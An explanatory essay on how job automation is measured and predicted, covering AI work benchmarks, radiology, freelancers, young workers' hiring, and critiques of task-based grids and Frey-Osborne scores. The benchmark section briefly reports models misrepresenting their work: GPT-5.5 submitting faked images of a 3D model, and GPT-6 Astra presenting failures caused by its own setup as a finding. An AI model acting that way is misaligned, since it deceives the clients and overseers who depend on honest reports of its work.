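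OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, introduced in 2025, covers 44 occupations. Experienced professionals compare a model's work with another professional's without knowing which is which. In the first round, the best model won or tied in just under half of the comparisons. By December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 had won or tied in 71 percent. That is a high score for a model several generations old, but it only measures preference, and a client who slightly prefers one document may still need to correct both.

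In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticize GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy. They argue that AI's effects are concentrated in a few valuable fields and that many tasks can't justify the price of the best models. Their own test has 206 tasks in areas such as chip design, law and cybersecurity. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, although they rate it poor at software engineering. This kind of test is useful for tracking the best models, but it can't measure how much work AI could do across the whole economy.

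The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is the most demanding of these tests because it gives no credit for partial success. It uses 240 real projects from the freelance platform Upwork. The projects include architecture, video animation, data analysis and 3D modelling, and took professionals a median of 11.5 hours. Human reviewers compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

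The best system completed 2.5 percent of the projects in October 2025. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1 percent, about twice the next model's score, according to the Chinese outlet 新智元 in *AI打工大排行* (2026). Part of the gain came from a second agent that reviewed the work like a demanding client and sent it back for changes. Fable 5 also had a spending limit of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models. It attempted only 218 projects because American export controls interrupted the test, but its score would be 14.6 percent even if all the remaining projects were counted as failures.

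The projects were worth a little over $144,000 in total, or about $600 each. If every Fable 5 attempt had used the full $150, each acceptable project would have cost about $930 in computing, not including the cost of paying someone to find the acceptable ones. At that price a client would do better to hire the freelancer. Newer models have since come out and the cost of AI is falling quickly, so this calculation may already be out of date.

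Checking the work was also difficult. AI graders overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold. In one 3D-modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked pictures of its model, which a reviewer could detect only by opening the model file. Software can test a proof or a calculation, but judging a building design takes much the same skill as producing one. In programming, tasks that take people longer are generally harder for AI, but 新智元 reports that this pattern did not hold across the mixed projects in the index.

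In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded models on tasks done by Epoch AI's own employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65 percent of the criteria on average, but if an employee had submitted any of this work, Epoch would have rejected it or asked for revisions. In one task, GPT-6 Astra planned a pilot experiment but set the tested models' output limit so low that 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

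The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that called for judgement. Epoch removed a basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a November retest in which none of six models, including the two newest, met Epoch's standard for employees.

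### Uneven results within one profession

AI researchers are highly trained, work almost entirely on computers and have unusually good access to AI. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI measured how much of its researchers' work its coding agents could complete without human help.

| Research tasks at OpenAI | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 46% in October, 23% in March |
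| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 35% in October, 13% in March |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 79%, August to mid-October |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25%, August to mid-October |

Agents do worse on longer tasks, but the kind of task matters much more. Their success rates differ by 54 percentage points between monitoring and serving code, and by 11 points between the two task lengths. Both kinds of work belong to the same profession, so long training can't explain why agents succeed at one three times as often as at the other.

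Ease of checking does not fully explain the difference either. Engineers can test whether serving code runs and how fast it is, so by that measure alone it should suit an agent. A likely reason for the low rate is that such code has to fit into a large running system, where a change can cause trouble far from where someone made it. Someone monitoring a training run, by contrast, mostly compares a stream of measurements with familiar signs of trouble.

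Whether delegating a task to an agent saves time depends largely on how often the agent succeeds. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, and checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour. If the agent succeeds 79 percent of the time, the researcher spends an average of about 1.1 hours per task checking attempts and redoing failures, which saves more than 60 percent of the time. At a 25 percent success rate, the average rises to 2.75 hours, which saves only 8 percent.

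*OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that OpenAI's researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the rise since March can't be attributed to better technology alone. The agents have improved less than the figures suggest if the researchers have learned to delegate suitable tasks, and more if they have started to delegate harder ones.

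In response to a hypothetical survey question, the median researcher was willing to give up 40 percent of the team's staff to keep the agents. But OpenAI still employs researchers to choose the questions, check the results and do what the agents can't.

### Why hospitals still employ radiologists

Radiologists are still in demand, although their work looks ideal for automation. Their images are digital, hospitals hold millions of them, and later tests often confirm or correct the diagnosis. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. American training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology positions in 2025, according to *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (Mousa, 2025). Average pay had reached $520,000, 48 percent more than in 2015.

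AI software can help radiologists screen for breast cancer. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports on a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women. Sweden normally has two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial, AI marked suspicious areas and sorted the scans by risk, so most scans needed only one reader. Radiologists with AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI cut radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent.

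However, radiologists spent only 36 percent of their time reading images in a study of three hospitals that Mousa cites. They spent the rest on work such as supervising scans, advising other doctors, teaching and carrying out procedures. If AI cut reading time by 44 percent throughout radiology, it would save about 16 percent of a radiologist's hours (0.36 × 0.44). That probably overstates the saving, because most scans already have only one reader.

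Growing demand can offset time savings of this size. If the time per scan falls by 16 percent, about 19 percent more scans would keep the same number of radiologists employed. Even if AI did all the reading, 56 percent more scans would be enough, provided radiologists' other work grew in proportion. Doctors order more scans when scans become quicker and cheaper, and older populations need more of them. But demand won't grow without limit, so it can help jobs last through partial automation but can't guarantee them permanently.

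The law also makes full automation harder. Regulators have cleared most radiology software to assist a doctor, and they ask for much stronger evidence before letting a system diagnose alone. A licensed physician normally signs the report and can be sued if it is wrong. Mousa notes that some American malpractice policies cover a diagnosis only when a physician has reviewed it. A hospital that removed the radiologist would save a salary but could become solely liable for a missed cancer.

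These rules could change faster than the rest of the job. If regulators and insurers allowed AI to read normal chest X-rays unsupervised, hospitals could automate that task at once, because the images are already digital. They would still need people to perform biopsies or debate whether a patient should have surgery. Similarly, Ethan Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, considers AI close to expert level at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, but adds that in most jobs using a computer is only one task among many.

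### Freelancers and young workers

Freelancers on Upwork have little of this protection. Clients usually buy a finished file, and most of the work requires no licence. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes research by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA, who followed 49,610 freelancers and about 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, demand in the categories most exposed to language models fell by about 7 percent.

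Siddiq and Zhang also measured how well a freelancer's education, work history, ratings and profile predicted who got hired. In the exposed categories, the combined predictive power of these signals fell by about 7.8 percent, while the hourly rate became a better predictor and clients moved towards cheaper freelancers. One would expect this if AI made good work less scarce, much as satellite navigation made the skill of London's taxi drivers less scarce. Some demand has also moved to other work. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours, although both companies benefit from that message.

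Evidence about ordinary employment is mixed. Economists usually compare occupations by exposure, a score for how far AI could perform or speed up their tasks. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs was 19 percent below that of their peers, but they did not find that workers in general were losing their jobs.

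The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) reports a similar pattern in France, where permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. Hiring can fall without a visible change in headcount because one year's recruits are a small part of any workforce. If a firm with 1,000 employees cuts its yearly hiring of young people from 20 to 15, its headcount falls by only half a percent.

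Beginners may be more affected because employers often give them small, clearly defined tasks and have a senior colleague check the results, which is also how people use AI agents. If so, firms are saving money by automating the work that used to turn beginners into experts, and they may be short of experienced staff in a decade or two. None of the three employment studies has followed workers long enough to test this.

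AI may not be the main reason for the fall in youth hiring. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring (Head Topics, *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, 2026). Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which points to a weaker labour market in general. That doesn't contradict the American and French results, which concern the difference between more and less exposed jobs. But that difference would also appear if firms had hired too many office workers during the pandemic. Researchers could better separate these explanations by comparing similar firms that adopted AI at different times.

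## What detail is lost when jobs are placed on two axes?

The studies of young workers compare occupations by a single exposure score, and the two-axis grid puts each occupation in a single cell. Both methods let economists compare hundreds of occupations at once, but both lose much of the information about each job. They lose it by averaging the tasks in an occupation, averaging the people who share a job title, using imperfect scales, and treating tasks as though a firm could automate each one without affecting the rest.

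### Averaging over tasks

Bookkeeping is a standard example of routine cognitive work. In a widely cited forecast, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne gave bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks a 98 percent risk of automation. Economists who had studied the same question for the OECD object in the World Economic Forum's *A robot is coming for your job?* (2016) that most of these clerks also deal with people face to face, which is much harder to automate. A clerk who asks a manager what a missing receipt was for is doing non-routine work, even though the occupation is classed as routine on the grid.

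An average can also give two very different jobs the same score. Suppose two jobs each have ten tasks of equal length. In the first, a machine can do five tasks completely and the other five not at all. In the second, it can do half of each task. Both jobs score 50 percent. In the first job, the employer can hand five tasks to the machine and perhaps merge two such jobs into one. In the second, a person still has to take part in every task, so the employer may save time without being able to cut a job.

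Averages also hide who gains and who loses when a job changes. *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (Freund and Mann, 2025) models occupations as bundles of tasks and workers as people with different strengths. When AI takes over some tasks, the others make up more of the job, and workers' pay depends more on how well they do them. For example, two bookkeepers might earn the same salary, one very fast at entering data and the other good at handling worried clients. Software that enters the data would make the second more valuable and the first less so, although both would keep the same title and the same place on the grid.

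The mix of tasks within an occupation also changes over time. In *Within Occupation Changes Dominate Changes in What Workers Do*, Freeman, Ganguli and Handel (2020) found that most of the change in American work from 2005 to 2015 happened inside occupations, not through people moving between them. An economist who rated each occupation in 2005 and then only counted the people in each cell would have missed most of that change.

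### Averaging over workers and workplaces

People with the same job title often do different tasks. *Revisiting the Risk of Automation* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage, 2017) estimated that 38 percent of American jobs were at high risk of automation when everyone in an occupation was assigned the same risk, but 9 percent when the estimate used survey data on individual workers' tasks. "High risk" here means an automation potential above 70 percent, according to Policy Network, a think tank.

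This cut-off can turn a small change in method into a large change in the result. Suppose an occupation has 100 workers, 40 with a risk of 90 percent and 60 with a risk of 60 percent. The average is 72 percent, so an occupation-level study counts all 100 as high-risk, while a worker-level study counts only 40, even though the average risk is the same in both. The fall from 38 to 9 percent therefore doesn't mean that machines can do only a quarter as much work as people had thought.

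The statistical method probably also explains some of the fall. The three economists estimated how existing scores for whole occupations varied with what workers did and who they were, rather than asking engineers to judge each worker's tasks. Predictions from a model like this usually vary less than the scores behind them, so fewer people end up at either extreme. Other researchers used the same survey with more detailed occupations and put 14 percent of jobs in OECD countries at high risk, as Josten and Lordan (2022) note in *Automation and the Changing Nature of Work*. They gave another 32 percent of jobs a risk of between 50 and 70 percent, just below the cut-off.

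Still, workers do differ, and some of the differences are between countries. An earlier study by the same team, *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016), found that 9 percent of jobs were automatable on average across 21 countries, but the share was 6 percent in Korea and 12 percent in Austria. Possible reasons include how firms organize work, how much they have already automated and how educated their workers are. For example, a clerk in Seoul may have fewer routine tasks left than a clerk in Vienna.

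Using narrower job titles does little to capture the differences between workers in the same occupation. In *Training, Automation, and Wages*, Falck, Guo and colleagues (2024) calculated a separate automation risk for each of more than 90,000 workers in 37 countries. They measured how far workers typically differed from the average for their occupation. The standard deviation was 16.7 percentage points for broad occupations, such as all protective service workers, and 16.9 for narrow ones, such as security guards alone. The second figure comes from fewer countries, because some report only broad groups, but there is no sign that narrower titles bring together people who do the same work.

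A spread of 17 points is large compared with the gaps between some occupations. The average risk was 40 percent for IT professionals and 44 percent for IT technicians, so knowing which of these two jobs someone has gives only a rough idea of that person's risk.

One reason workers in the same occupation differ is that employers train some of them for different work. Falck and colleagues found that workers who had recently received job training had an automation risk 4.7 points lower than similar workers in the same occupation who had not. The trained workers did more negotiating, teaching, advising and complex problem-solving. This can fit with Feng and Graetz's theory that firms prefer to automate work that takes long training, because a task that takes years to learn can be expensive to staff even if a short course helps someone who already has a job move to other tasks. The 4.7-point difference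 also depends on older judgements about what is hard to automate, which treated complex reasoning as a barrier that AI has since weakened.

*Putting Tasks to the Test* (Autor and Handel, 2009) surveyed workers in the United States about the documents they read, the mathematics they used, the people they dealt with and the physical work they did. Occupation accounted for only about 26 to 56 percent of the variation in these measures. Industrial psychologists usually treat the rest as error, because two people can describe the same job differently. But Autor and Handel found that workers' answers helped to predict their pay even within an occupation. Random mistakes would not predict pay, so at least part of the variation reflects real differences in the work.

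The same job can also involve different tasks in different places. In *The Geography of Job Tasks*, Atalay, Sotelo and Tannenbaum analysed job advertisements and found that differences within occupations accounted for between 10 and 50 percent of the gap in tasks and technology between large and small American labour markets. Jobs in larger markets involved more interaction with people and more use of software, and workers there were more specialized. An accountant in a small town might do a client's books, taxes and payroll, while one in a large city might do only payroll.

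### Choosing what to measure

Nobody can directly measure how routine a task is, so economists choose stand-ins from the available ratings. Autor, Levy and Murnane chose five from the DOT. O*NET offers many more, and *Measuring the Routine and Non-Routine Task Content...* (Mihaylov and Tijdens, 2019) found nearly as many ways of combining them as there were papers. One popular measure of routine cognitive work adds together ratings of how important it is to repeat the same tasks, how important it is to be exact and how structured the work is. Counting exactness can make non-routine work such as surgery seem more routine than it is.

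Mihaylov and Tijdens tried to avoid stand-ins by reading all 3,264 tasks in an international list of occupations and deciding whether computer-controlled machines could do each one. In about 16 percent of the 427 occupations they analysed, at least 70 percent of the tasks were routine. These occupations employed roughly 11 percent of Dutch workers. Judging tasks directly is closer to the definition of a routine task than rating finger dexterity is, but it requires thousands of judgements. Some will be wrong, as the two researchers acknowledge, and others will go out of date.

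Jeong and Lee (2024), in *Measuring Routine and Cognitive Task Indices Using Large Language Models*, used two AI models to score 23,825 tasks from 0 (not routine) to 1 (fully routine). One task was preparing page layouts and typography instructions for a printer. One model gave it 0.4 because it involves design decisions, and the other gave it 0.7 because much of the work is marking up and pasting. Jeong and Lee averaged the two models' scores, which gives 0.55 for this task. A reader who saw only the average might think every step was moderately routine, when some steps follow rules and others don't.

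Asking workers doesn't settle the matter either. Autor and Handel asked people how much of their workday they spent on "short, repetitive tasks". Sixty-three percent of transport workers answered "almost all the time", the highest share of any occupational group, compared with 47 percent of clerical workers. Many people apparently counted driving or serving customers as repetitive because they found it monotonous, although neither follows fixed rules. Workers tended to report more repetition in jobs with higher O*NET scores for routine manual work, and less in jobs with higher scores for routine cognitive work. Autor and Handel concluded that combining the two into a single scale "sacrifices important detail".

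A study of share prices has the same problem with manual work. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, measured weekly growth in AI use from records of 380 trillion tokens, the small units of text that language models process. They worked out how closely each company's share price moved with that growth, and then which occupations its employees worked in.

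| Manual work in an occupation | Association with AI exposure, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| All manual work combined | Small and not statistically significant |
| Routine manual work only | −0.36 |
| Non-routine manual work only | +0.30 |

An occupation one standard deviation above average on both kinds of manual work would have a combined effect of −0.06, which is close to zero. Judging by the combined score alone, manual work would seem to make no difference, even though the two kinds have strong, opposite associations that cancel out. These figures measure how investors value companies as AI use grows, not which jobs machines will take. Task and skill measures together also explained no more than 11 percent of the variation between occupations, so the example is mainly useful for showing how a combined scale can fail.

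Even similar abilities can have opposite relationships with automation. O*NET classes both finger dexterity and arm-hand steadiness as fine manipulation. Josten and Lordan looked at occupations that earlier researchers had considered safe from automation and used patents and news reports to decide which had recently become automatable. Jobs that needed finger dexterity were more likely to be classified as automatable, while jobs that needed a steady arm and hand were less likely. This result is fragile, because the two abilities often occur in the same jobs, and a regression with dozens of overlapping abilities can easily give two of them opposite signs. But it is one more reason to be careful with a single score for "manual skill".

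The choice of scale can change where displaced workers seem to go. Economists who use three or four broad categories usually find that less educated people who leave routine jobs move into physical service work. Scotese (2022), in *Task reallocation*, built a larger set of measures from 162 O*NET ratings and followed Americans who were young in 1979. Among those without a college degree who left routine work, between 45 and 64 percent entered occupations that relied heavily on some kind of abstract task, such as managing people or working with technical systems. Only 17 to 23 percent entered non-routine physical work. Most of the moves into abstract work came with higher pay.

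Scotese's counting method may explain part of this contrast. Scotese classed an occupation as intensive in a task if it ranked in the top tenth for that task, and treated four of the five groups of non-routine tasks as abstract, so an occupation had more ways to qualify as abstract than as physical. The study also covers only one generation. Even so, broad categories had made it hard to see that many people without degrees did work that required judgement or technical knowledge.

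### Small adjustments in routine jobs

Any scale also depends on what people write down about a job. On paper, an assembly worker repeats a short sequence of movements, so the grid puts assembly in the routine manual cell. In *Robots, Industry 4.0 and Humans, or Why Assembly Work Is More than Routine Work* (2016), the German sociologist Sabine Pfeiffer found that workers also deal constantly with small variations in parts, materials and machines, often before these develop into a fault. They rely on experience, including how a part feels or a machine sounds, and seldom record what they have done because the line keeps running.

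If a manager automates only the written procedure, the small adjustments workers make may go unnoticed until the machine stops. Suppose one part in 200 has a rough edge, and a worker turns it slightly to make it fit. At 1,200 parts a shift, the worker does this six times. The job description doesn't mention it, and the worker might not either if asked. A robot that can't make the same adjustment will need help six times a shift, or the firm will have to buy more uniform parts.

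Factories have still automated a great deal of assembly, often by improving the parts rather than the robot. But the firm has to pay for that improvement, and a scale from routine to non-routine doesn't measure that cost.

### Treating tasks as separable

Most measures score each task separately and then add up or average the results. That works if failing at one task doesn't affect the others, but many jobs are sequences in which every step has to succeed. If a machine completes each of ten steps 95 percent of the time, and the failures are independent, it completes the whole sequence only about 60 percent of the time (0.95<sup>10</sup>), even though its average across the steps is 95 percent. To complete 95 percent of the sequences, it would need to succeed at each step about 99.5 percent of the time.

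The problem is worse if the machine can't do one of the steps at all. Gao and Huang (2026), in *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability*, give the example of a task with five actions. Four score 1 because AI can do them perfectly, and the fifth scores 0 because it is physical or a mistake could be fatal. The average of 0.8 suggests that the task is nearly automated, but a person still has to be there to finish it. Gao and Huang therefore give each task its lowest action score. The idea comes from the economist Michael Kremer's "O-ring" theory, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

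Sometimes the tasks in a job depend on each other in ways that can't be described as a sequence. Autor and Handel point out that each flight attendant has to do both social and physical work. A bouncer's physical strength also makes their words more persuasive, so a machine that only talked would be less persuasive even if it said the same things.

The weakest-action rule, however, overstates how hard some jobs are to automate, because firms can sometimes separate tasks that used to be done together, as they did with warehouse software and restaurant kiosks. In both cases, the firm reorganized the work so that a person did the remaining step for many orders or shelves instead of waiting beside the machine. Jobs vary greatly in how easily firms can do this, and neither axis of the grid measures that difference.

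### Six jobs compared

The table compares six jobs on seven things that can hold automation back. The entries are rough judgements about typical workplaces. "Human presence" means the value customers or colleagues place on having a person there.

| | Fast-food cook | Bouncer | Factory welder | Bookkeeper | Taxi driver | Radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell on the grid | Manual, but disputed | Non-routine manual | Routine manual | Routine cognitive | Non-routine manual | Non-routine cognitive |
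| Variation in the setting | Low | High | Low | Low | High | Low for scans, higher for procedures |
| Need for touch | High for wrapping and cleaning | High | Low if clamps hold the parts | None | Low | None for scans, high for procedures |
| Cost of an error | Usually low | High | High if a flaw stays hidden | Medium | High | High |
| Legal responsibility | Mostly the restaurant's | Personal, for any use of force | Mostly the manufacturer's | Shared with the client | The driver's, or the operator's if there is no driver | Personal, for a signed report |
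| Human presence | Low value | Essential to the job | No value | Some value | Low value for many riders | Some value |
| Can someone check the result? | Yes, at a glance | Often not | Partly, with tests | Mostly, since accounts must balance | Yes for a trip, not for rare dangers | Often only later |
| Labour cost | Low | Low | Middling | Middling | Low to middling | Very high |

The two axes put bouncers and taxi drivers in the same cell because both work in changeable surroundings where a mistake can injure someone. But a bouncer sometimes has to take hold of people, while a car has to avoid touching them. Teaching driverless taxis to handle lane closures would bring engineers no closer to a robot that could take a struggling customer downstairs.

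Fast-food cooks and factory welders fall in the same cell if fast-food cooking counts as routine, as Feng and Graetz argue. Both work in controlled environments. On a car assembly line, clamps hold rigid metal in the same place every time, so a robot can follow the same seam all day. A cook has to handle soft food at several stations, and a robot at one station rarely has enough work to pay for itself.

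The same job title can also cover work that belongs in very different rows of this table. A welder who repairs a cracked pipe on a building site works on an unfamiliar shape in an awkward position, perhaps only once. That work has more in common with replacing a broken windshield than with welding in a car factory.

The bookkeeper and the radiologist are in different cells, although much of their work is similar for a machine. Both spend much of the day on digital records that need no physical handling. The grid separates them because people can state the rules of bookkeeping but not the rules for recognizing a tumour, and machine learning has made that difference much less important. The radiologist stays employed mostly because of factors in other rows: the consequences of a missed cancer, the need for a signature on the report, and the procedures that need hands. The high salary, however,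 gives hospitals a strong reason to automate whatever they can.

### Other schemes with two axes

Some later writers have kept two axes but changed what the axes measure. In *AI Superpowers* (2018), the investor Kai-Fu Lee drew one chart for cognitive work and another for physical work. On both charts, one axis runs from work with little social contact to work that depends on it. On the cognitive chart, the other axis runs from optimizing a clear goal to creativity and strategy. On the physical chart, it runs from low dexterity in a structured environment to high dexterity in an unstructured one.

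Lee's charts improve on the original grid by including social contact and the setting of physical work. But the physical chart puts dexterity and unstructured surroundings on a single line, as if they always increased together. Driving a taxi takes little dexterity in very unstructured surroundings, while wrapping a burger takes a lot of dexterity in structured ones, so neither has an obvious place on the line. If both went in the middle, the chart would imply similar progress in automating them, when progress has been very different.

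Gao and Huang's 2026 model uses technical capability and risk instead. Four language models rated 2,087 work activities from 0 to 3 for how well AI could do them and from 1 to 5 for how much harm a failure could cause. A formula turned each pair of ratings into an automation score.

| Ratings for an activity | Automation score |
|---|---|
| AI fully capable, low risk (1 or 2) | 1.0 |
| AI fully capable, moderate risk (3) | 0.7 |
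| AI fully capable, severe risk such as a lawsuit (4) | 0.3 |
| Fatal risk (5), whatever AI can do | 0 |
| AI not capable (0), whatever the risk | 0 |

On this scale, AI that could draft a binding contract perfectly would still score only 0.3 for that task, because a mistake could end in court. The risk axis covers the consequences of mistakes, which the original grid leaves out and which matter a great deal in medicine and security. Data scientists had the highest overall score, at 0.71. Only 41 of 923 occupations scored 0.6 or more, and just over half scored below 0.3.

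Dishwashers and oral surgeons both scored zero. The instructions to the language models put complex physical work at the lowest level of capability, which is probably enough to explain the dishwashers' score. For surgeons, the danger to the patient would be enough on its own. The shared score hides an important difference, because a robot with better hands might do a dishwasher's work fairly soon, but a hospital would require much more before letting it operate. Lee also used two axes but reached the opposite conclusion about dishwashers, placing them in his "danger zone" of jobs most likely to be lost.

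Gao and Huang loosened and then tightened the penalties for risk, and their ranking of occupations hardly changed. This gives the ranking less support than it seems to, because the changes affected activities that AI could already do, and physical work that scored zero stayed at zero. The ratings also came from small language models from 2024, so they are a doubtful guide to what AI can do in 2026. On a sample of 100 activities, a panel of 31 experts closely agreed with the models' ratings of capability. Where the models' ratings of risk differed from one another, managers and legal experts on the panel rated the risk higher, at 2.86 on average compared with 2.51.

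### What two axes can capture

The two-axis grid was designed to explain changes across the whole American workforce, not to describe a single workplace. For that purpose, many of the details it leaves out may cancel out. If some bookkeepers have more routine tasks than average and others have fewer, an economist can still predict how cheaper computers will affect demand for bookkeepers as a group.

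There is also evidence that a few broad dimensions capture much of how jobs differ. Ahmad Alabdulkareem and colleagues, in *Unpacking the polarization of workplace skills* (2018), mapped which O*NET skills tend to occur in the same occupations. They found two clusters, one social and cognitive and the other sensory and physical. High-paid occupations relied more on the first cluster and low-paid ones on the second. Mihaylov and Tijdens, who based their scores on a classification of 3,264 tasks, found that the scores were moderately to strongly correlated with three earlier indexes. Scotese's finer measures also showed the general movement out of routine work.

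This evidence supports the cognitive-manual axis much better than the routine one. Alabdulkareem's two clusters separate mental and social skills from physical ones, but do not show that routine work forms its own group. A few dimensions also don't always capture most of the variation. When Autor and Handel combined their survey questions into three scales, the scale for physical and repetitive work captured 69 percent of the variation in the answers behind it, compared with 42 percent for the scale for work with information and 44 percent for the scale for work with people.

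The features that best distinguish occupations from each other may not be the ones that make them hard to automate. For example, clubs can't replace bouncers with machines mainly because the job requires restraining violent adults. Very few occupations require this, so it accounts for almost none of the variation across the labour market, and a statistical summary would leave it out.

Adding more factors also has a drawback, because with seven factors and only six jobs, anyone can find a reason why a particular job has or hasn't been automated, especially after the fact. If fast-food cooks had disappeared ten years ago, someone could have used the same table to explain why, citing the controlled kitchen, the minor consequences of an error and the ease of checking a burger. Nobody has established how much weight each factor should have, or whether the weights are the same for a kitchen and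 a hospital. A longer list of factors is an improvement on two axes only if it also predicts what happens to jobs whose outcome is not yet known.

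## Do more detailed models predict automation better?

Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013) is the best-known attempt to predict automation from a longer list of factors. They argued that the two-axis model was too narrow because machines had begun to do non-routine work such as driving, and estimated that 47 percent of American workers were in occupations at high risk of automation. Economists have since compared their risk scores with changes in employment and found that the two-axis model predicted those changes better.

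### How Frey and Osborne built their scores

Frey and Osborne started with 70 occupations they felt confident judging. Together with a group of machine-learning researchers, they read each occupation's O*NET description and asked whether computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data. They answered yes for 37, including fast-food cooks, accountants and taxi drivers, and no for 33, including lawyers, waiters and plumbers.

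They then chose nine O*NET ratings to represent three barriers to automation:

- Perception and manipulation: finger dexterity, manual dexterity, and how often people work in cramped spaces or awkward positions.
- Creative intelligence: originality and knowledge of the fine arts.
- Social intelligence: social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others.

Frey and Osborne used a statistical model to find which combinations of ratings went with a yes, and then to calculate a probability of automation for each of 702 occupations. The occupations with a probability above 0.7, which they called high-risk, accounted for 47 percent of American employment in 2010.

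To check the model, they fitted it to half of the 70 answers and used it to predict the other half. Given one occupation they had marked as automatable and one they had not, the model ranked the first higher about 89 percent of the time. This is good evidence that their answers were consistent, but it doesn't show that they were right. If the group had wrongly marked every office job as automatable, a model that predicted their answers well would have made the same mistake.

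The headline figure also depends heavily on the cut-off for high risk. Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, found that the share of workers at high risk falls from 64 percent with a cut-off of 0.5 to 31 percent at 0.9.

Coelli and Borland also question some of the original 70 answers. Accountants and auditors interview workers, confer with company officials and design accounting systems, so it is hard to see why the group considered all of their tasks automatable in 2013. The group also assumed that enough data would be available, which ignored the work of collecting it.

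A more basic problem is that occupations needing more manual dexterity tended to get a higher probability of automation, even though Frey and Osborne had chosen dexterity as a barrier. One likely reason is that jobs with a lot of handling tend to need little originality or persuasion. The group had also marked some manual jobs, such as dishwashing, as fully automatable.

### Four occupations since 2013

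| Occupation | Probability of automation | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-food cooks | 81% | Robots can fry food and fill bowls, but people still do most of the work |
| Security guards | 84% | Cameras and alarms do much of the watching, but many patrol-robot trials have ended |
| Accountants and auditors | 94% | Decades of financial software have not reduced their numbers |
| Software developers | 4% for applications, 13% for systems software | AI agents now complete some programming tasks that would take a person hours |

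Frey and Osborne's clearest mistake about what machines can do was giving software developers a low probability of automation. They expected creative intelligence to protect science and engineering, and for the same reason gave mathematicians a probability of only about 5 percent. Steele and Cruz (2026), in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, cite research showing that freelance job postings in writing and programming fell by about 21 percent between 2023 and 2025.

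The scores for cooks and guards look too high, probably because the model gave physical difficulty so little weight. But Frey and Osborne gave a timeframe of "perhaps a decade or two", which has a few years left, so the scores could still turn out to be accurate.

Accountants are a different case, because machines did take over much of their calculation. In *Predicting AI job exposure*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans recalls that in the late 1970s some accountants used the first spreadsheets to finish month-long projects in a few days. The number of accountants kept growing anyway. Businesses asked for more analysis because it had become cheaper, and new regulations added to the work.

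### A test against employment from 2013 to 2018

Four occupations are too few to judge 702 scores. Coelli and Borland compared 701 of the scores with the percentage change in each occupation's employment between 2013 and 2018, giving larger occupations more weight.

Frey and Osborne had not tried to forecast employment, which also depends on demand, wages and regulation, so Coelli and Borland chose a lenient test. They asked whether employment grew more slowly in occupations with higher scores, and whether the scores still helped predict growth after accounting for each occupation's cell in the two-axis model.

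| Information used | Difference in growth between a score of 0 and a score of 1 | p-value for the score | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frey-Osborne score | −6.6 points | 0.006 | 2.4% |
| Frey-Osborne score and two-axis cell | −2.7 points | 0.345 | 8.4% |
| Two-axis cell | | | 8.2% |
| Frey-Osborne score and routine task intensity | −1.6 points | 0.704 | 5.4% |
| Routine task intensity | | | 5.3% |

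The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the scores had no real relationship with employment. The scores alone had some predictive value. According to the first row, employment in an occupation scoring 0.9 would grow by about 5.3 points less over five years than in one scoring 0.1. After accounting for each occupation's cell, the difference shrinks to about 2.2 points, which could easily be due to chance.

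Adding the scores to the cells raised the variation explained only from 8.2 to 8.4 percent. The scores were equally redundant in a test that used Autor and Dorn's measure of routine task intensity, calculated for the 666 occupations with suitable data. Starting the comparison in 2010 did not make them more useful either.

The scores added so little because they largely repeated what the cells already showed. About 81 percent of employment in routine cognitive occupations was high-risk, compared with 12 percent in non-routine cognitive ones. Where the scores differed from the cells, they could be badly wrong. Frey and Osborne rated personal care aides as high-risk, yet employment in that job rose from 1.14 million to more than 2 million in five years.

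This is the strongest evidence for the simple model, but it supports only part of the model. Employment grew by about 12 percent in both non-routine cells and by 11 percent in routine manual work, but by only about 1 percent in routine cognitive work. The cells were useful because they separated office and sales jobs from the rest, while knowing whether a manual job was routine would have been almost no help.

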